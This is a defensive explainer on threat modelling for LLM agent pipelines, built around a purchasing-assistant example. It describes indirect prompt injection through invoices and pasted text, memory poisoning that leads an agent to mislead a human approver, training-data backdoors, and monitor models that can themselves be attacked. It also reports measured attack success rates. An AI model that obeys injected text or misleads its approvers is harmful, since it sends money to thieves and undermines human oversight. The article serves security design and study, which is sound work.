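# Threat modelling for AI systems: prompt injection, data poisoning and Zero Trust between agents

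## AI agents and the software around them

Threat modelling means working out who could attack a system, how, and with what effect. Software built around language models needs its own threat models because it reads text written by strangers and increasingly acts on it by running commands, sending messages or moving money. An attacker might plant material in a model's training data (data poisoning), or give a working model text that it then follows as an instruction (prompt injection). One proposed way to limit the damage is Zero Trust, a security design that checks every request against policy and accepts none merely because of where it comes from.

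A clerk might ask a company's purchasing assistant to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 pounds. A coordinating agent receives the request and divides the work. A reading agent opens the invoice, a PDF that arrived by email, and extracts the amount, the invoice number and the bank details. If something is missing, such as a purchase order number, the coordinating agent queries the supplier's own agent, which runs on the supplier's machines. A payment agent, the only one with access to the company's bank account, then transfers the money. The clerk has written only one sentence of the text that determines where the money goes, and outsiders have written much of the rest.

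The assistant raises two questions. How could an attacker influence what it does? And when an attacker succeeds, what limits the harm?

### One stream of tokens

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into a list of integers, each representing an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. A fact can affect the answer only if it is in the window or the model learned it in training.

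The application's standing instructions, the user's request, a retrieved document and the result of a database lookup all go into the same sequence. OpenAI (2025) published the layout for its gpt-oss models. A marker token opens each message, a short header gives its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and further markers separate the header from the content and close the message. In one example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model emits a call to a weather function. The application adds the function's reply, sunny and 20 degrees, to the sequence as a tool message, then runs the model again on the whole sequence. When instructions conflict, the roles rank from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

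Models learn that ranking in training, and nothing else in the model enforces it. A database engine can keep a command separate from the values it works on, so that no value runs as a command, but a language model has no equivalent separation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that passes CVs to a model for scoring. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

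Role markers carry some information, and their influence can be measured. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. They used identical web text under each set of markers so that the classifiers could not learn from style. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with user-message markers around the entire conversation. In that model, gpt-oss-20b, the wording of a passage counted for far more than its label. They found much the same in other models when they placed user-style text inside tool messages.

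### From model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives almost the same definition. A tool is any function the surrounding program will run for the model, such as a web search, a file reader or a bank transfer.

The surrounding program assembles a prompt that includes a list of available tools, then calls the model. The output is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. It repeats this loop until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that one user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

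The model in the payment agent never contacts the bank directly. It emits a request, which ordinary code either carries out or rejects, and that code can include a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. The loop also accumulates text. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous prompt, so a document the agent read at step three is still present at step forty. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues from that.

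Developers can also split a job among several agents. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent analyses the user's query and assigns tasks to several subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each task description includes an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. Each subagent searches using its own context window and returns condensed findings to the lead. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, but such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The models date from 2025, but the result explains why a company would accept the extra cost and complexity.

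In the purchasing assistant, this division keeps the raw PDF out of the coordinating agent's context, which is useful if the PDF contains hostile content. The coordinating agent receives the reading agent's summary instead, but it cannot tell from that alone whether an account number came from the invoice's payment details or from a line of hidden text.

### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open protocols now carry much of this traffic. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools. The host, which is the application that holds the conversation, creates clients. Each client talks to exactly one server, a program that offers tools, resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made templates). According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers; the full history stays with the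 host. The company's bank connection and its accounting database could each be an MCP server, and the bank server would need to receive only a payee, an amount and a reference.

This isolation keeps servers apart from one another, but the host can still combine the results they return. If it places text from the accounting database and text from the bank in one context window, a sentence from either can affect the next call to the other.

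In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. The version it released that month puts the name of the requested tool in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without parsing the rest. It also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, such as confirmation from the user. The client then resends the call with the answer attached. A bank server could use this to make the clerk confirm a new payee, but its developer decides whether to do so. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers fall outside that sandbox and must supply their own guardrails.

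Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August 2026 it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, its skills, its network address and the credentials a caller must present
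- a task, the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed"
- a message, made up of text, files, links or structured data
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced

The company's coordinating agent can query the supplier's agent about the missing order number and follow the state of the task, but by design it cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The card does not solve this, since the supplier writes it. Ghumare compares the card's list of example skills to product copy, because other agents use that list to choose where to send work.

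### Where data enters, and who controls it

Data reaches a system like this at several stages, often run by different organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) mainly distinguishes attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a developer fits the model to a very large body of text, much of it collected from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would need about 11 trillion tokens of training data, more than any team of human reviewers could read. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers and human ratings, and a company that adopts the model may fine-tune it again on its own data. Whatever the model learns at either stage stays in its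 parameters and carries over into every later use.

Other material arrives while the system runs. In retrieval, the application searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. Saved memory is the notes an agent writes to storage and reads back later. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan this way because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. Live input is everything else that arrives during the job.

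For the purchasing assistant, the inputs and the people behind them look like this:

| Input | Stage | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pretraining, fine-tuning | The model's developer, and the authors of the web pages it collected |
| Standing instructions | Live input | The company's own developers |
| Tool descriptions | Live input | Whoever operates each MCP server |
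| The clerk's request | Live input | The clerk |
| The invoice PDF | Live input | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Replies from the supplier's agent | Live input | The supplier, and anyone whose text that agent has read |
| Supplier records | Retrieval | Company staff, often copying what suppliers sent them |
| Notes on earlier invoices | Saved memory | The company's agents, working from suppliers' documents |

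The items in the last two rows look internal because they are on the company's own systems, but much of their content came from outside.

### Identity, permission and measurement

Security engineers separate the question of who is making a request from the question of whether the request is allowed. NIST's glossary defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before granting access. It lists many senses of *authorization*, but the one that matters for agents is verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". MCP handles authorization mainly through OAuth, an existing standard under which a service issues digital credentials, called tokens, that grant access to particular resources. These are unrelated to the tokens a model reads.

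If the supplier's agent authenticates correctly, the company knows that the reply came from that agent, but not that the account number in it is right. The payment agent can likewise pass both checks while sending 4,200 pounds to a thief, because it is the payment agent and is authorised to pay invoices.

Least privilege limits the damage such a mistake can do. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes giving each entity only the minimum resources and authorizations it needs for its function. The reading agent needs to open one PDF and return a few fields, so it should have no access to the bank. The payment agent's needs are harder to define, and a general-purpose assistant's are harder still. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to set least privilege when an agent's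 necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The project it proposes also excludes, for now, external agents from untrusted sources, which could well include the supplier's agent.

Researchers mostly compare attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. The rate depends on how they define the goal and which attacks they try. Ye and colleagues asked an agent that could run commands and had a local file of secrets to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the file away. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Standard injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Those results alone would have made most of the models look close to safe, but an attack the researchers designed themselves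 succeeded 56% to 70% of the time across the models.

Small success rates also need careful interpretation. If an attack fails in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.03)^100 is roughly 0.05. An attacker can usually try again, too. At a 2% success rate, someone who sends the company fifty hostile invoices has a 1 − 0.98^50 chance, or about 64%, of getting at least one through. That assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the same text goes to the same model fifty times, but an attacker can vary the text.

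## Threat models for AI pipelines

Before testing starts, a threat model sets out what a system's owner wants to protect and from whom, what those attackers can do, what counts as success, and what the analysis assumes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modelling more loosely, as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy.

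### The parts of a threat model

Assets are the things worth protecting. For the purchasing assistant, they include the money in the bank account, the prices suppliers have quoted in confidence, and the ability to pay bills on time. Microsoft advises teams to add less traditional assets, such as users' trust and the correctness of responses. An assistant that reports the wrong invoice total damages both, even if no money moves.

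*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts adversaries' goals against generative models into four groups: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), extracting private information, and getting round the owner's restrictions on using it. A thief who redirects the 4,200 pounds wants an integrity violation, in which the assistant seems to work as usual but pays the wrong account.

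Access is what the adversary can control or query. The same taxonomy distinguishes control of training data, control of the model's parameters, the ability to query the model, and control of resources that the model will read while working. Someone who can only email an invoice to the company has the last of these and possibly no other. A supplier whose agent exchanges messages with the coordinating agent has something closer to query access, because that agent can send one reply, see the response and try another.

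Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. Keeping the prompts and the choice of model secret is weak protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks developed on openly downloadable models also work on closed ones, so an attacker can prepare without access to the target.

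A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Course material from Tufts University gives conventional examples, such as the line between the public internet and a private network, and advises that data crossing a boundary may need validating or blocking.

Everything else is an assumption: the bank's systems work, the clerk is honest, and the supplier records are accurate. Writing these assumptions down lets a colleague challenge them. The last one is already open to challenge, because much of the content in those records came from suppliers.

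A threat model is easy to confuse with other security work. It might include the threat that a stranger could use an invoice to redirect a payment. A list of vulnerabilities would include the flaw that makes this possible, perhaps a PDF reader that passes hidden text to the model. In a red-team exercise, people would send such invoices to the working system to see which ones succeeded. A risk assessment would estimate the likelihood and cost of the theft, and someone would then decide whether the company can accept that risk. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends too much on the application.

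### From a diagram to a set of controls

The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result was good enough.

The usual answer to the opening question is a data-flow diagram. Teaching notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggest identifying the users, the active components, the stored data, the trust boundaries and the movement between them. For the purchasing assistant, the most useful item to trace is the account number, which travels from the emailed PDF, through the reading agent's summary and the coordinating agent, into the payment agent's request to the bank's server.

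In ordinary software, an engineer can often mark the boundary where the PDF enters and validate the data there. Language models make this harder because the reading agent's summary is an internal message between company components, yet a stranger may have determined every word of it. A team drawing this diagram should therefore label each arrow with its sender and everyone else who could have influenced its content. The label on the request to the bank would then include the supplier.

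The team then asks what could go wrong at each crossing and picks a response. It can remove the crossing, for instance by telephoning suppliers instead of querying their agents. It can also limit what a component can access, add a check, or plan to detect the problem afterwards and reverse it.

The next step is review, and the Manifesto places continuous refinement above a single finished document. This matters for AI systems because when a company switches to a new version of a model, every agent's behaviour may change even though nobody has altered the diagram or the company's own code.

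"Did we do a good enough job?" is the hardest of the four questions to answer. A convincing test would give the same system, with known flaws, to several teams that use threat modelling and several that don't, then compare how many flaws each team found and how many false alarms it raised. The Manifesto is based on its authors' experience, and neither it nor the AI-specific guides discussed below include such measurements. The evidence here that threat modelling finds real flaws is thin, and the argument for it is mostly that a team can't defend an attack route it has never written down.

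### STRIDE and where it fits badly

A team that asks "what can go wrong?" without a guide will list only the threats its members happen to remember. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, gives them six categories of threat to consider. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* describes engineers checking each element of the data-flow diagram against these categories, each of which Microsoft pairs with the security property it violates.

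| Category | Property violated | Example in the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief emails an invoice under a real supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder edits the supplier records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (being able to show who acted) | A clerk denies having requested a payment |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One supplier sees another's prices |
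| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of invoices brings the agents to a halt |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The reading agent gains access to the bank |

All six apply to software that contains agents, and most of the examples would be the same without AI. They are harder to apply to attacks that break no rule the software enforces.

The STRIDE memory aid does little to help an analyst anticipate a genuine supplier sending an invoice with a hidden instruction. The supplier has impersonated nobody. Tampering means changing data without authorization, but suppliers are entitled to write their own invoices. The payment agent gains no privilege when it pays the wrong account, because paying invoices is its job. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone has tricked into using its legitimate authority for their own purposes. An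 analyst could still classify the attack as elevation of privilege, since the supplier has in effect borrowed the agent's access to the bank. But the analyst would have to know about the attack already, and a memory aid is supposed to help find attacks the analyst hasn't thought of.

Poisoned training data is similarly hard to classify. A person who posts misleading text on their own website has not tampered with anything, even if a developer later collects the page and trains a model on it. Repudiation is also an awkward fit, because a log can prove that the payment agent sent the money without showing whose text caused it to.

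Microsoft now writes that AI creates attack surfaces that do not fit neatly into classic threat models, for three reasons: models do not behave the same way every time, they are trained to comply with instructions, and tools and memory let a failure spread. The first is a problem for methods that analyse a system element by element. An engineer can ask whether a database will release a record without a password and expect one answer. Whether a language model will release it is a matter of probability and depends on how the request is worded.

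Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE lacks the scope to cover data poisoning, attacks on models, or interactions between agents. The claim about poisoning is a little too strong, because someone who breaks into a company's document store and plants a false record has committed tampering, which is one of STRIDE's categories. STRIDE has trouble when the false record comes from someone who is allowed to add data.

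### What the AI catalogues add

Several bodies now publish lists of AI threats that fill these gaps. The lists overlap, so a team working through them would record the invoice with a hidden instruction at least four times, as indirect prompt injection (NIST), prompt injection (OWASP's list for language-model applications), agent goal hijack (OWASP's list for agents) and agent goal manipulation (Huang's framework, MAESTRO). The lists differ mainly in the other information they include about this threat.

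NIST's taxonomy is the most precise about the attacker. It lists the goal and the access required for each class of attack, so a team can rule out attacks that its adversary could not mount. It is weaker on agents. Vassilev and colleagues gave them two paragraphs in March 2025 and noted that research on them was at an early stage. The taxonomy also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as the reading agent misreading 4,200 as 42,000 and losing the company money.

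A team would turn to ATLAS, kept by the US research organisation MITRE, for evidence that attacks work. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two of the tactics are native to ATLAS: gaining some level of access to a model, and preparing an attack offline, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

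ATLAS is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that updates now come monthly and that coverage of agents has expanded. These counts reflect how many attacks people have documented and are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. The maturity label, which gives the level of evidence behind each technique, is more helpful. For example, "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

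ATLAS can also help a team decide where to intervene. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A company still has to map attacks on its own system, because a general catalogue cannot show which of the company's agents can reach the bank.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, offers a ranking. Its August 2026 list for language-model applications, as SC Media gives it, runs:

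1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources)
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how retrieval systems store and search text)
10. improper output handling

OWASP (2026) says it tested practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition of its list. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, or if people recorded a successful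 injection under its consequence, such as a data leak. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The success rates that Ye and colleagues measured with their own attack are a better reason to worry about prompt injection than its rank.

Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so that a bad output turns into a damaging action. In a statement released with the list, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has an interest in the result. His point still holds for the purchasing assistant, where a payment agent that can send any amount to any account is the most dangerous component in the diagram.

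OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce its ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. They write that these risks are not theoretical and give a named example of six of them, but not of identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust. So the support was weakest for the threats most particular to multi-agent systems, at least when the list came out.

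Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates the human-trust entry with an assistant that tells a finance worker a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false record in the assistant's memory has corrupted the verification, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. An attacker can therefore get past a human approval step by misleading the approver.

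MAESTRO, which Huang wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is the broadest of the group. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks (the software toolkits that developers build agents with)
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability (testing and monitoring)
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and each other

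The team lists threats layer by layer, looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks them by likelihood and impact, then plans, installs and monitors its defences. The search across layers is the most valuable step because it can reveal attacks that separate teams, each checking only its own layer, could miss. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers at layer 4 and plants false data in the agent's store at layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model at layer 1.

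Layers are a poor substitute for trust boundaries, though. The company's coordinating agent and the supplier's agent both belong to layer 7, so the layers don't show the trust boundary between them, which is the most important one in the diagram. Huang gives example scenarios for several arrangements of agents but no case of a team using the framework to find something it would otherwise have missed.

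None of these catalogues has an obvious category for an invoice that prints a thief's account number in the usual box. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, and the model reads it correctly. Under STRIDE, the attack is clearly spoofing, which is a good reason to keep using STRIDE alongside the newer catalogues.

### The purchasing assistant, boundary by boundary

The table below applies all this to the running example. It is illustrative, and a real company would have more rows.

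| Boundary | Attacker | Route | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to reading agent | Someone posing as a supplier | False bank details, printed openly or slipped in by a hidden instruction | Payment goes to the thief | Code compares the account with the supplier record and holds any mismatch until staff phone a known number |
| Supplier's agent to coordinating agent | The supplier, or someone who has taken over its agent | A reply that asks for more than the missing order number | Other suppliers' prices leak, or the amount rises | Replies fill fixed fields; the coordinating agent has no access to other suppliers' data; the amount must match the order |
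| MCP server to the company's host | The server's operator, or an intruder there | A changed tool description | An agent sends data to the wrong tool | Staff approve each version of a description; code refuses any other |
| Supplier documents to saved notes | A supplier | A note that falsely records a check as done | Later payments skip the check | Code never accepts a note as proof of approval |
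| Coordinating agent to payment agent | Anyone whose text reached the coordinating agent | A well-formed request for a false payment | Payment goes to the thief | Code checks payee, amount and invoice number, and caps the daily total |
| Payment agent to the approving clerk | Anyone whose text reached the payment agent | A reassuring but false summary | The clerk approves a fraud | The approval screen takes payee and amount from the bank request itself |
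| Model developer to the company | Someone who planted training data, or altered the model | A backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) | Any agent may misbehave | The same payment checks and cap |

The account comparison in the first row works only if the supplier record is accurate. If a clerk once copied a thief's account details into that record, the false invoice will match it. This is why the threat model had to state the assumption that supplier records are accurate.

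### Assuming the attacker controls the model

Ordinary code or a person carries out every control in the table, and none requires a model to recognise an attack. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control what an agent's model outputs.

To find the most damage an agent could do, the team lists every action its access allows and picks the worst. A payment agent with unrestricted use of the company's account could empty it. Suppose instead that code outside the model caps payments at 20,000 pounds a day and allows only approved payees, and that staff check the books every five working days. The company can then lose at most 5 × 20,000 = 100,000 pounds between checks, all of it to approved payees. This limit does not depend on the attack success rate, so a more effective attack would not raise it.

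The main argument for designing this way is that nobody can reliably make models resist attacks. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing defences against indirect prompt injection did not give full protection, and suggested designing systems on the assumption that attacks would succeed. In August 2026, OWASP similarly advised assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and constraining what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Good test results do not remove the problem, since evaluations can miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

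The assumption also means the team does not need to predict the cause of a failure. A hidden instruction, a backdoor, a false note in memory and an accidental misreading can all lead to the same bad payment request, and one cap limits the damage from each. The assumption also changes what counts as a safeguard. A company might ask a second model to review the payment agent's requests, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that models used as detectors can be attacked themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. The second model may well reduce the number of successful attacks, but it does not limit how much can be lost.

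Critics can fairly object that this assumption is too pessimistic to design by. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a year, five of them are hostile, and 2% of hostile invoices fool the model. The company would then expect 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. At 4,200 pounds per attack, the expected loss is 420 pounds a year, whereas paying staff five pounds to check each invoice by hand would cost 5,000 pounds a year. Under the assumption, developers also get no credit for progress, because a model fooled by 70% of attacks is treated the same as one fooled by 0.1%. Applied consistently, the assumption would rule out any tool whose worst use is unacceptable, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

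That arithmetic wrongly assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who finds an invoice that works will send more of them, and will not stop at 4,200 pounds if the agent can send 400,000. At 400,000 pounds each, the same 0.1 successes a year would cost 40,000 pounds a year on average. A spending cap in code costs almost nothing per invoice and is worth having whichever amount is at risk. If the cap holds, checking every invoice by hand is much harder to justify. The worst case is therefore a good guide to how much access an agent should have, while measured success rates help in deciding how much more to spend on the remaining risk.

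Under a milder version of the assumption, a model is suspect only after it has read something an outsider could have written. Vassilev and colleagues phrase their advice on injection this way, as a precaution for models exposed to untrusted input. The coordinating agent could then act freely on the clerk's request until it received the invoice summary, which would restore much of its usefulness. But a backdoor is already in the model's parameters before the clerk makes a request, and for backdoors they recommend treating the model itself as an untrusted component. A company that adopts the milder version is trusting the model's developer and, to some extent, everyone whose text the developer collected.

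## Prompt injection and where it enters

Most rows of the purchasing assistant's threat model start with an outsider whose text ends up in a model's context. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows that text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3 would abandon a translation into French if the passage contained an instruction to write something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and explained that it mattered because developers were building products by joining strangers' text to their own prompts. Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

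In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, which matters more for agents. The attacker leaves an instruction somewhere the application will later read, such as a web page, and the victim is the person using the application. The paper's demonstrations included one on Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them.

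A hostile invoice is an indirect injection, but pasted text is harder to classify. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website adds an instruction to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor pastes the instruction into a chatbot without reading it. If the clerk pasted such text, the attack would arrive inside the clerk's own request, even though the clerk would be a victim. It is therefore safer to classify an injection by who wrote the text than by the channel it came through.

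### Jailbreaking, confused deputies and SQL injection

In jailbreaking, the user is the adversary and wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

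Not everyone follows this usage. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's ATLAS both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, since both work through crafted input. This grouping can mislead a company choosing a defence. Developers train models to refuse requests for weapons or abuse, but paying an invoice is an ordinary request. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat injection as the way in and jailbreaking as the step that overcomes a refusal. They point out that injection alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. The payment agent routinely makes payments, so a product that blocks jailbreaks might not protect it.

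The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

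Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy proposes using a capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

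A deputy can be confused without any injection. The compiler expected a file name and used what it received as a file name, so it did not mistake data for an instruction. The same happens when a thief prints a false account number in the usual box of an invoice. Injection is another way to confuse a deputy, and it does little harm when the deputy has no authority worth stealing. Goodside's translator, for example, could only print a silly sentence. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because programmers can repair the classical flaw but, on this view, can't remove the risk from a model. Capabilities would still help. If the payment agent held one that allowed it to pay only a single approved supplier, a hidden line naming another account could still confuse the model, but the agent couldn't pay that account.

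SQL injection looks like the closest analogy to prompt injection. A website that looks up users by name might join a fixed command in SQL, the language of database queries, to whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command, for example to delete the whole table. Database engines keep the command and the input apart through parameterised queries, in which the programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately.

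In 2022, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, a call that took the instruction and the data as separate parameters. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate parameters for instruction and input, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought this separation would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures. David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because engineers who remember how SQL injection was fixed may wait for an equivalent patch. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had spent years adopting databases without the protection, and David C fears the same pattern with language models.

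### The argument that no fix inside the model is complete

The pessimistic case has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.
2. Natural language has no grammar that separates them.
3. Training gives a model only a tendency to follow the right instructions.

If all three hold, nobody can guarantee that a model will never follow an instruction it should have treated as data. But each is weaker than it looks in some respect.

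The shared channel is a fact about ordinary language models. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn it into a proof. A model begins by replacing each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same vector in the clerk's request as in a stranger's invoice. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

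½ × (1 − D)

where D is the total variation distance between the trusted and untrusted distributions. D is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.98 the observer is still wrong 1% of the time, and any overlap at all leaves some error.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens. But a model's later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the markers that give its role, and the resulting representations might in principle never overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that they do, and evidence from current models supports this assumption. Ye and colleagues used a model's internal activations to measure how strongly it confused injected text with text from a trusted role, across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The overlap is therefore real, but its degree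 varies, and better training might reduce it.

Pant and colleagues prove that such a model can't guarantee that its decisions about tools and permissions depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, whatever its encoding. They present this requirement as a minimum, and meeting it falls far short of resisting injection, because a model that obeyed every hidden instruction, however encoded, would meet it. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave permission decisions to a component outside the model.

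The shared channel is a design choice, and researchers have tried changing it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that "pay" in an invoice had a different vector from "pay" in a request. They then fine-tuned several open models on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. On one benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The shared channel therefore causes part of the problem, but labelling every data token did not eliminate it. The rotated vectors still pass through the same layers as everything else, and the model still has to learn to treat them differently.

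Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the remedy for SQL injection relies on SQL's strict grammar, and that English has nothing like it. This is why the remedy doesn't carry over to free text. Much of the rest of an invoice can still be held to a strict format. If ordinary code accepts only eight digits as an account number, no sentence can get through that field.

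But those eight digits can still be a thief's account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data would not be enough, because hostile data can end up in a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Conversely, the assistant is supposed to act on some text that is grammatically an instruction from an outsider, such as "Please pay the account below within 30 days."

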